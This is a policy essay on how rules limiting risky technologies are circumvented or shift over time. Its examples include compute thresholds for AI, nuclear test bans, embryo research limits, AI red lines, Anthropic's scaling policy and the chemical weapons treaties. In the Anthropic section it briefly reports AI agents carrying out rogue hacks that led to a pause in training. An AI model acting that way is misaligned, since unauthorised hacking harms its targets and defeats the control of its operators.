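Relabelling requires no new product. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific research exemption in the international whaling rules, an example that Yew and colleagues take from the security expert Bruce Schneier. They also describe how Chrysler imported a small 2001 vehicle as a passenger car to avoid a tax on light trucks, then removed the rear seats so that it counted as a light truck under more lenient environmental rules.

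Relabelling is harder to spot when the label depends on a prediction. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new abilities. The pause covered experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or better at spreading through the air between mammals. It initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them.

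In 2016 the NIH warned EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity working with a laboratory in Wuhan, that its planned experiments on hybrid bat coronaviruses might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that they did not, since nobody had shown that the virus it was building on caused disease in people. The NIH accepted this but told the charity to stop and report if any hybrid grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the agency said that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker, and that EcoHealth had failed to report the result promptly. EcoHealth disputed this. (The viruses were too distantly related to the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic.)

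This case is a warning even if everyone involved acted in good faith. Whether the pause covered an experiment depended on what researchers expected it to do, and the people best placed to say were the researchers seeking the funding. The ten-times rule was closer to a bright line, but it applied only after someone had made the virus. The pause also did not cover privately funded work.

### Moving abroad

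In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and generally let companies export only software with short keys, at first of 40 bits. In 1999 RSA Data Security opened a subsidiary in Australia, where local engineers could write software with stronger encryption to sell worldwide. That year researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The count shows how little a national limit could achieve once other countries had the skill, but it is poor evidence of how much work moved because of the rule, since many of those products would have existed anyway. The United States dropped most of the controls in 2000.

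Leahy and Alfour expect AI companies to move work abroad, as RSA did, if the United States bans new data centers, possibly to China or the United Arab Emirates. A few programmers with laptops can write encryption software anywhere, but training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, which are difficult to move and hide. The United States also already restricts where such chips can go. Relocation is therefore slower and more visible for an AI company than it was for RSA, at least while training needs that much equipment.

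A ban can also reduce a government's influence over whoever continues the work. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay on an internet forum, describes a hypothetical scenario in which the US government, out of fear, shuts down the country's AI laboratories but cannot rule out research elsewhere, and so disempowers itself. The scenario assumes that no other country follows the American example.

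### What happens to a limit on training compute

Developers can get around a limit on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, in several of these ways at once. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the best available measure for deciding which general-purpose models deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and risk. The EU's AI Act applies extra scrutiny above 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in 2025, required reports above 10²⁶, or above 10²³ for models trained on genetic sequences.

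Unlike a treaty limit on cruisers, a compute threshold weakens even if nobody tries to avoid it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that computing costs money, so developers would try to use less of it even without regulation. If better methods triple the efficiency of training every year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today will need a ninth as much in two years. A regulator who leaves the threshold at 10²⁵ will by then be allowing, without scrutiny, models that would have taken up to 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the rule began.

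Tripling is towards the high end of recent estimates. Leahy and Alfour, citing the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, report that OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 may have cost about $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent now costs about $73. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year over seven years. But some of that drop comes from better and cheaper chips, which do not reduce the number of operations needed for training.

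In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) re-examined an earlier estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, which is also a factor of about 2.5 a year. In small models, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or a factor of about 1.5 a year. Much of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The table applies all three rates to a capability that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today. The last column gives the time before a project with a tenth of that computing power could reach the same capability.

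| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after 2 years | FLOP needed after 5 years | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 years |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²² | 2.1 years |

Developers can also get around a threshold on training compute by using more computing when a model answers questions. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* discusses OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that does better on hard problems when it reasons for longer before answering. Writing 100,000 words of reasoning instead of 1,000 takes about a hundred times as much computing per question, but adds nothing to the training total. The article also raises concerns about training spread across many sites. This doesn't reduce the total either, so a threshold on training compute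 would still legally apply. But inspectors would find the total harder to check, and developers could get around a limit on the size of any one data center.

The cheapest way around a rule is often distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to Leahy and Alfour, China has used public access to American systems to make its own versions that are nearly as strong. A compute threshold would cover little of this. Training takes roughly six operations (FLOP) per parameter (an internal number that training adjusts) for each token (a word or part of a word) of data. At that rate, training a model with 30 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold.

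Suppose its developer then trains it on 4 billion more tokens, all written by a much stronger model. This adds 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 0.02%. The EU also counts the computing used to generate such data, but even if the stronger model has a trillion parameters, writing the tokens takes only about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. Training the stronger model took far more computing, but another company did that, and it isn't included in the total.

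Leahy and Alfour conclude that governments should ban superintelligence itself, since a ban on data centers restricts only one of the things needed to build it. Their ban would legally cover every way of building superintelligence, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. But inspectors cannot look for superintelligence before it exists, so they have to look for chips, data centers and training runs. Leahy and Alfour accept this, since their proposed treaty would also monitor and regulate precursors. Developers could then try to get around the monitoring, just as they could with a ban on data centers.

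Companies may find it harder to switch from building data centers to improving algorithms than some analyses suggest. Researchers need computing power to test whether a new algorithm works, so a shortage of computing power could also slow progress on algorithms. A rule that people can bypass at some expense still delays the technology it restricts.

### A margin below the danger point

One way to prevent evasion is to ban more than the use people fear. In 2002 nearly everyone in American politics opposed cloning babies. Researchers cloning animals had used 31,007 eggs to produce 267 live births, and many of the offspring had crippling or fatal defects. But scientists wanted to clone human embryos for research, and law professor Capron's *Placing a Moratorium on Research Cloning* proposed stopping that too, for three to seven years.

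Capron reasoned that cloning for research and cloning to produce a baby were identical until somebody either took cells from the embryo or put it in a womb. The people who had announced plans to clone babies probably lacked the skill to make a viable embryo, but they might steal one from a laboratory that could. A woman might also ask a court to let her carry an embryo that researchers had cloned from her, and Capron thought some judges could agree. Once she was pregnant, no court would order an abortion to enforce the ban. He argued that delaying research cloning would do little harm because useful treatments were years away, and admitted that all this was a matter of "prediction not of proof".

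Congress enacted neither ban. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and nobody has yet produced good evidence of a cloned baby. So the margin appears to have been unnecessary, although this may be more because cloning people is difficult than because anyone showed restraint. Capron himself noted that Britain could safely allow the research because its regulator knew how many embryos laboratories had created and what became of them. American officials had no such records, and a margin is most useful when the government cannot see what happens just below the line.

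A limit on training compute could also include a margin. If experts thought that 10²⁶ FLOP was dangerous, legislators could set the limit at 10²⁵. The table suggests that this tenfold margin would last between two and six years, not counting the effects of longer reasoning or distillation. The government would have to keep lowering the limit to preserve the margin, whereas Capron's moratorium could expire once regulators had caught up. At the faster rates in the table, the limit would have to fall about a hundredfold or more within five years, and it would begin to restrict ordinary companies and universities.

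### Clauses against circumvention

A rule can also forbid circumvention in general terms. In SALT II, signed in 1979, each side promised not to get around the treaty through other countries or in any other way. Such a clause covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet, but somebody has to judge what counts as circumvention, which turns the bright-line rule into a standard.

Rival states may have no judge to settle what a rule means. SALT I prohibited converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones, but the two sides never agreed on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept. The Soviet Union then deployed a missile much larger than the one it replaced, and the United States could complain but could not show a violation.

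The clause has more force inside one country, because a court or an agency can apply it. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, gave chip companies an informal version in late 2023. If they redesigned a chip around a limit, she warned, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Her department had just added Nvidia's two slower chips to the controlled list, a year after setting the original limit. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new rules. The government extended the controls to the H20 too, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy institute, in April 2025, about sixteen months after Raimondo's warning and under a different president. A few months later it agreed to license sales of the chip again.

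### Lists that governments can amend

The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for keeping up with industry. The parties can vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the vote binds all of them. To add a new family of chemicals, they have to negotiate an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

Restricting HFCs required an amendment to the original treaty. Small island states and others proposed one in 2009, and governments agreed on it in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, 29 years after the treaty itself. The Kigali Amendment requires rich countries to cut their use of HFCs by 85% by 2036, and most developing countries to cut theirs by 80% by 2045. It is a success by the standards of treaties, partly because manufacturers already had replacements to sell. But governments had time to be slow because warming builds up over decades. At the rates in the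 table, a compute threshold would become meaningless long before 29 years had passed.

A domestic agency can act faster than a treaty conference but may still be too slow. The European Commission can adjust technical parts of the AI Act without new legislation, but The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act* (2025) describes even this process as slow and often politicized. It suggests that the law should set triggers for its own revision, such as a certain number of reported incidents. This would work for harms that occur in small increments, but not if the first serious incident were the catastrophe the law was meant to prevent. In that case, legislators would do better to lower the threshold on a fixed schedule.

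Regulators could also change what the rule measures. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that regulation could begin once a company spends a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, whatever the size of any one model. That would cover a large developer that found a more efficient method, though perhaps not a small company that distilled somebody else's model. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* would keep the compute threshold as a first filter and then test the models that exceed it for dangerous abilities. Testing would exempt harmless models above the threshold but miss dangerous ones below it. It also suits licensing better than a ban, since exemptions turn a ban into regulation.

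Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining limits on training compute, limits on how people can use the finished models, and identity checks on customers who reach them through the cloud. A rival would find it much harder to get around all three than any one of them. Distillation, for example, might escape a compute limit but run into restrictions on how many questions a customer can ask. The layers are less useful against relocation, since a developer who moves to a country with none of these rules escapes all of them. Chatham House accepts that circumvention tends to happen in gaps between national systems, and concludes that layered controls work only if allied governments run them jointly.

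## Does drawing a line give away everything on the permitted side?

Even a rule that nobody gets around can disappoint its supporters because of what it allows. Suppose campaigners who think no laboratory should keep a lethal virus propose a limit of ten millilitres. The limit may stop laboratories from keeping more, but the campaigners will find it harder to object to amounts within it. They have made a pre-emptive concession by giving up part of their demand before the bargaining started.

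People who raise this objection can mean three different things:

- Legitimacy: once a government forbids one part of an activity, the rest looks approved.
- Bargaining: a modest opening demand becomes the most that campaigners can win.
- Retreat: the line moves as soon as somebody reaches it.

A line can have one of these faults without the others. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a good case for examining the worry that a line legitimizes what it permits, because the line never moved and the ban left a great deal permitted.

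### Nuclear tests go underground

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground if no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The three governments had discussed a complete ban for years but could not agree on inspections. Seismographs could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites. By 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union was offering two or three. Other countries could detect explosions in the air without visits, from the fallout.

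The approximate totals below, for the three signatories together, follow the counts of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

| Period | In the air, in space or under water | Underground |
|---|---|---|
| July 1945 to the treaty | 455 | 120 |
| The treaty to September 1992 | 0 | 1,200 |

The signatories of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty carried out about twice as many tests after it as before, and ten times as many underground. The period after the treaty was longer, 29 years compared with 18, and no later year came close to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union together held about 175 tests. But the treaty did not stop anyone from developing new warheads.

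The treaty may even have committed the United States to more testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officers, would support it only if the government kept up an aggressive programme of underground tests, which the treaty did not ban. President Kennedy promised such a programme to win over the Senate.

The treaty also removed the public's greatest fear, fallout, which had put radioactive strontium into children's teeth and led parents to march in protest. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) described how quickly Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons after 1963 and counted the treaty among the reasons.

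Defenders of the treaty reply that fallout was a serious harm in itself. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from weapons tests peaked in 1963, at about 0.11 millisieverts, and has since fallen by more than 90 percent. France and China did not sign, and exploded nearly 70 more devices in the atmosphere, the last in 1980.

They also argue that the treaty led towards a complete ban. The three governments said in its preamble that they were seeking an end to all tests. In 1991 other members used its amendment clause to force a conference on extending the ban to underground tests. The United States opposed the extension and could veto it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996, by which time all five original nuclear powers had stopped testing. It is still not in force because some of the countries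 that must ratify it have not done so.

The second step took thirty-three years, and a complete ban might have come sooner if fallout had kept people angry. But in 1963 the likely alternative to a partial ban was no treaty. The same three countries had stopped all testing in late 1958 without a treaty, and that halt was far shorter than the partial ban. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961, and a record number of tests followed in 1962.

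### The fourteenth day

The 14-day rule on embryo research gives better evidence about retreat. It allows scientists to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for no more than two weeks after fertilization. An American ethics board proposed the limit in 1979, and a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock did so in 1984. At around 14 days, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee could have defended other stages, but a limit set in days is easy for anyone to check.

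The rule made the permitted research legitimate, as its supporters wanted. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from the politician Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research in Britain, but it ran out of time. Five years later members voted 364 to 193 to allow research up to 14 days. Opponents of all embryo research could fairly complain that the limit had helped defeat them.

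For most of the following decades the rule went untested because nobody could keep an embryo alive for two weeks. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 or 13 days, then stopped to respect the limit. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed longer experiments from its list of prohibited research. It suggested that regulators could consider them case by case, if the public supported this and national law allowed it.

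The society relaxed its limit five years after the limit began to restrict research. Much of the long record of compliance came from earlier years, when the limit did not restrict research. But the society could not change any country's law. Britain's fertility regulator proposed a 28-day limit in 2024, but the limit in British law is still 14 days. A profession can change its own limit more easily than a legislature can repeal one, especially when repeal would reopen a bitter argument.

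### A call for red lines that named none

A red line is a limit, declared in advance, that nobody may cross, whether or not it is precise or enforced. In September 2025 campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urges governments to agree on such limits for AI, with ways to enforce them, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. With less than a month to go, governments have not reached such an agreement.

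The call itself specifies no red lines. Its website suggests some possible ones without endorsing any, such as bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human permission.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum about AI safety, complained that he read the call expecting to find a red line and never found one. He thought its examples were too vague to help. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, models arguably already make it easier to develop terrible weapons, and he could see no natural point at which self-replication begins. He invented three bad red lines, against AI that threatens many jobs, spreads inaccurate information or takes water from communities short of it, and argued that nothing in the call distinguished them from its own examples. He expected trouble when signatories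 discovered that they had agreed to different things.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who directs the French Center for AI Safety and helped lead the campaign, answered that putting a specific line in the text would probably have killed it. The organizers were unsure of the wording, and Segerie thought some versions would do more harm than good. He saw the call as a first step and thought diplomats and scientists would have to work out the lines. He also argued that a threshold can be useful without being natural. He said regulators in aviation and nuclear power settle on something like a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, and that having a figure matters more than how many zeros it has.

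Segerie is right that an arbitrary number can work, as speed limits do. But aircraft engineers can estimate failure rates from tests and accident records, and nobody has a comparable way to estimate the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe.

The call is an unusual bargaining move. It concedes nothing, because it does not specify what would be permitted, but it also gives governments nothing definite to accept or refuse. Its website recommends red lines as the "lowest common denominator on which states can agree". People who worry about pre-emptive concessions would say that negotiators should settle for the lowest common denominator only at the end of negotiations.

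David Manheim, a policy researcher, argued in early 2026 that the discussion had come too late for most of the popular proposals for limits on AI. One was that AI should never act independently online, an ability that companies now sell. When a model approached one of these limits, he wrote, people argued over definitions while the company released it. Manheim doesn't object to lines that governments enforce, but he thinks each line that people draw and then ignore weakens the next, until even a deadly attack carried out with AI's help might seem like one more crossed line.

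Karl von Wendt, a writer whose earlier list of red lines Manheim had used as an example, objected that criminal law is still necessary even though murders happen. The comparison supports Manheim more than von Wendt, because states catch and punish murderers. Manheim's examples are open to dispute, however. One reader replied that a chatbot cannot supply the controlled ingredients, expensive equipment and practical skill that chemical weapons require, and Manheim disagreed about how hard these are to obtain. If a line is vague enough, people can cross it without anyone being able to prove it.

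### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic drew a line for itself in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set capability thresholds, and a model that passed one required stricter protection against misuse and theft. If the company could not provide that protection, it was supposed to pause.

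Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped that promise in February 2026. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. The company still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances, including when it has a clear lead but lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and when every relevant competitor can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. It kept its existing safeguards and added public safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

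Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it is hard to tell when a model has passed a threshold. Its models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer show the risk was low, but longer studies did not show that the risk was high. The company also said that the American government had moved slowly on safety and that no single company could meet the later requirements. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". In the new policy, the company argues that if only careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

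Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not reached the next thresholds, because finding that they had could force a damaging pause with little public benefit. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

A survey from the same month shows how such pressure could work. Anthropic could no longer use automated tests to rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a threshold for doing AI research, so it relied mainly on the opinions of sixteen employees. Five said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could after three months of improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic rechecked with those five, found that each had either misread the question or become more doubtful, and reported the result as none out of sixteen.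 The five may well have been mistaken, but a company that rechecks only the answers that would trigger its rule will tend to find that the rule has not been triggered.

The company had also changed its requirements earlier, in May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard. It narrowed the standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model, reasoning that the dangers in question did not depend much on insiders. That may be correct, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a line moved because the evidence improved or because somebody had reached it.

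Critics disagree about how firm the original promise was. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the rewrite as a matter of trust and says the company abandoned many commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an escape clause that covered only an extreme emergency in 2023, but from 2024 let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They add that the company let people believe the promise was firmer than this. On balance they prefer an honest statement to a commitment Anthropic would not have kept, though they worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the new reports.

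Anthropic has since slowed down, although no promise obliged it to. It paused some training in September after AI agents carried out hacks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In November it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. These decisions suggest that a company can be careful without a binding rule, but they also leave the company to decide how long each pause lasts.

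Anthropic did hold two other lines in early 2026, when it refused to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US military. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites this refusal as encouraging. Anthropic could keep those limits as long as it was willing to lose the contract, without having to measure what a model could do or wait for its rivals.

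### Asking for everything

Demanding a total ban and letting opponents argue it down may help campaigners avoid pre-emptive concessions, but it can also drive the other side away. *First Offers as Anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) gives the tactic some support. In its simulated negotiations, whoever made the first offer tended to get the better price, and the first offer strongly predicted the final price. However, *Starting High and Ending with Nothing* (Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2012) found that extreme first offers offended people and made them more likely to walk away.

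Suppose a complete ban is worth 10 to a campaign and a licensing law is worth 4. If the campaign asks for licensing, it has a 50% chance of success, for an expected value of 2. If it asks for the ban, it has a 5% chance of success, and if it fails it can still ask for licensing.

If a failed attempt at a ban leaves the chance of licensing at 50%, asking for the ban first is worth 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 4, or 2.4. The ban is the better opening demand as long as the later chance of licensing stays above about 39%. If the campaign annoys so many legislators that the chance drops to 20%, the value falls to 1.26, and demanding a ban has made an attainable law much less likely.

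Karnofsky argues that very burdensome safety rules with modest benefits provoke a backlash against safety measures in general, and that overreaching is damaging while political support is weak. He was writing about company policies, where the people who resent a rule may also have to carry it out. Legislatures can be more forgiving. Powell's attempt to end embryo research failed, but Parliament still adopted a strict limit on it five years later.

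The example leaves out what happens after a campaign wins the smaller law. Licensing could make a later ban less likely by satisfying the public, as the test ban seems to have done, or more likely by creating inspectors and records that make a ban easier to enforce. Campaigners can reduce the risk of the first outcome by stating the larger aim in the smaller agreement, as the 1963 treaty did in its preamble, although a stated aim does not bind anyone to a date.

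### Radical tactics and radical demands

A total ban might also help moderates by making their proposals look reasonable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested it in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, with two online experiments on 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, always described the same way, and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied how radical the other group was, distinguishing its tactics, such as peaceful protest or property destruction, from its agenda.

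Participants supported a moderate group more when another group used radical tactics. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more. A radical agenda did not have the same effect.

A later study found a similar effect of disruptive tactics outside the laboratory. Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed the same British people before and after the group Just Stop Oil blocked a motorway around London in 2022. Those who became more aware of the group also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a conventional environmental charity.

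These results give little support to the hope that a call to ban superintelligence will make licensing look moderate. In the experiments, radical methods helped the moderates, but the campaigners behind the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 used a very conventional method, an open letter, to make a radical demand. The experiments also do not show that a radical demand hurts moderates. They measured how participants felt about organizations, whereas a campaign for a ban also has to persuade legislators, who may judge a proposal by its cost or by who supports it.

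### What Americans tell pollsters

Recent polls suggest that many Americans would accept either a ban or regulation, so a campaign for one may not take support from the other. The polls also suggest that people's answers depend heavily on what "stop" means.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026) found that 86% of American adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed. When asked separately to choose among four statements about what companies should do, 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% preferred to slow down. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that 14% wanted to continue at the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster.

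The 86% who supported safety standards overlap with the 30% who chose to stop, so the two figures don't compare support for regulation with support for a ban. Respondents had to choose between stopping and the other three speeds, but they could support the standards either way. Since only 14% did not support the standards, at least 16% of all respondents must have supported them and also chosen to stop. The option to stop was also a moratorium rather than a permanent ban.

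A stricter version attracts much less support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults surveyed by CBS News and YouGov that month wanted AI "stopped completely". Most thought the United States had to develop AI to stay competitive, and wanted development to slow down. The question covered AI as a whole, including the tools people already use, so the result is weak evidence of how people view a ban on superintelligence alone.

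In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the Statement on Superintelligence, reported that 64% of American adults thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a conditional ban that a regulator might one day lift. In an October 2026 poll, 64% of respondents also said AI was developing "too fast" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The question did not mention a remedy, so supporters of a ban and supporters of licensing can both claim that majority.

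## What happened when states banned biological and chemical weapons?

Governments banned chemical and biological weapons in stages. A 1925 protocol prohibited only their use in war. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons altogether, and a 1993 treaty did the same for chemical weapons. Only the 1993 treaty provided for inspectors, so comparing the three helps separate the effect of a ban from the effect of enforcing it.

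An even earlier agreement failed just as the bypass objection predicts. In 1899 a conference at The Hague banned projectiles designed to spread poison gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres, Belgium, released chlorine from canisters instead. Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that the wording technically allowed this. By 1918 gas had killed an estimated 90,000 soldiers.

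### From a ban on use to a ban on possession

The *Geneva Protocol* (1925) grew out of an American proposal to stop the export of poison gas. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) describes how that proposal failed at a conference on the arms trade. Countries without a chemical industry objected that they would have no gas while their rivals kept making it. The delegates also had no good way to tell a war gas from an ordinary industrial chemical. A ban on use avoided both problems because it applied equally to producers and buyers and did not require sorting the chemicals. Late in the talks, a Polish general, Kazimierz Sosnkowski, persuaded the conference to add bacteriological weapons. He argued that they were cheaper than gas, that a country could make them in complete secrecy, and that nobody could control where an epidemic spread.

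Members agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Zanders explains that this made the protocol a contract. Once one side used gas, the other could use it in return. The protocol also did not protect colonies, rebels or countries that had not joined. Britain, France and the Soviet Union each declared that they would stop being bound if an enemy broke the protocol, so in practice it banned only the first use of gas.

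Under the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, so they can't keep any for retaliation. They had nine months to destroy existing stocks. But the treaty didn't set up an organization to carry out inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, could veto an investigation.

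The *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993) bans chemical weapons just as absolutely, and adds the enforcement that the biological treaty lacks. Within 30 days of joining, each member must declare any chemical weapons it owns and where they are. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, then check the declaration, monitor the stockpile and watch its destruction. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection of almost any site in another member's territory, though none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

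| | 1925 protocol | 1972 biological treaty | 1993 chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned between members | Banned in effect, since nobody may have the weapons | Banned |
| Development and possession | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Retaliation in kind | Allowed | Banned | Banned |
| Existing weapons | No duty to destroy | Nine months to destroy or convert | Ten years to destroy, under inspection |
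| Declarations | None | None | Within 30 days, then regular updates |
| Inspections | None | None | Weapons sites and chemical plants |
| Members | 146 | 189 | 193 |

The protocol's partial ban did not prevent a complete one, though 68 years passed between the first treaty and the last. Partial bans raise the worry that they concede everything outside them, and the protocol did leave stockpiles legal. The United States and the Soviet Union later built enormous ones. But Zanders argues that the protocol laid the foundation for both later treaties. The biological treaty also committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and those talks took 25 years, according to Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare*.

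### Banning a purpose

The delegates of 1925 could not separate war gases from industrial chemicals because many chemicals are both. Phosgene, a choking gas used in the First World War, is also used to make plastics and medicines. An outright ban on phosgene would have closed factories, but armies could have stockpiled it if the treaty had left it off the list.

The later treaties solve this with the general-purpose criterion, under which a chemical or germ counts as a weapon because of what its owner intends to do with it. Zanders traces the idea to technical committees of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. Under the chemical treaty, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless it passes two tests. The owner must intend it for a permitted purpose, and must hold only types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are:

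- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

A plastics factory can legally keep 500 tonnes of phosgene, but if the army pumps some of it into artillery shells, that part becomes a chemical weapon. A laboratory that keeps ten tonnes of sarin, a nerve agent, and calls it research fails the second test, which concerns quantity, because no research needs so much. This test lets inspectors measure the amount of a chemical instead of relying on intentions, which they can't observe.

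Quantity is much weaker evidence of a weapons programme in biology than in chemistry. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, but a small sample of anthrax bacteria can grow into a large one within days. A lawful vaccine laboratory may therefore look much like the start of a weapons programme.

The criterion is a standard rather than a bright-line rule, so it covers poisons nobody has invented yet. Soviet chemists secretly developed a family of nerve agents called Novichoks. The treaty's members did not add them to its lists until 2019, but using one to poison somebody was already a violation in 2018. Because the ban depends on what a chemical is for, a developer can't get around it by changing the molecule, the way German troops got around the ban on gas projectiles by using a different container.

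### The regulations underneath the ban

Inspectors can't visit every place that holds a toxic chemical, so the chemical treaty lists the chemicals that need special attention in three schedules. These determine which chemicals members must declare and which plants they must open to inspectors. OPCW's *Scheduled chemicals and riot control agents* (2024) stresses that the schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is.

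- Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin, mustard gas and the plant toxin ricin. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, and may transfer them only to other members.
- Schedule 2 covers dangerous chemicals that industry uses in modest amounts. One is thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes that is also a precursor of mustard gas. A plant must declare its work above a threshold that ranges from one kilogram to one tonne, depending on the chemical.
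- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Another is triethanolamine, which goes into personal care products but can also be turned into a blister agent. A site must declare if it will produce more than 30 tonnes in a year, according to the UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025).

Some entries on the list cover a whole family of molecules, so a slightly altered version of one will usually still be covered. The OPCW plans 241 inspections of industry in 2027, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Several thousand plants are subject to inspection, so most will probably go years between visits.

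The Chemical Weapons Convention's prohibition takes up only a few lines, but it depends on thresholds, forms, exemptions and an international staff, which are much of what case-by-case regulation requires. But the OPCW cannot approve a chemical weapon, however good the applicant's reasons, and officials use their judgement only to decide whether something is a weapon.

### The biological ban and the Soviet Union

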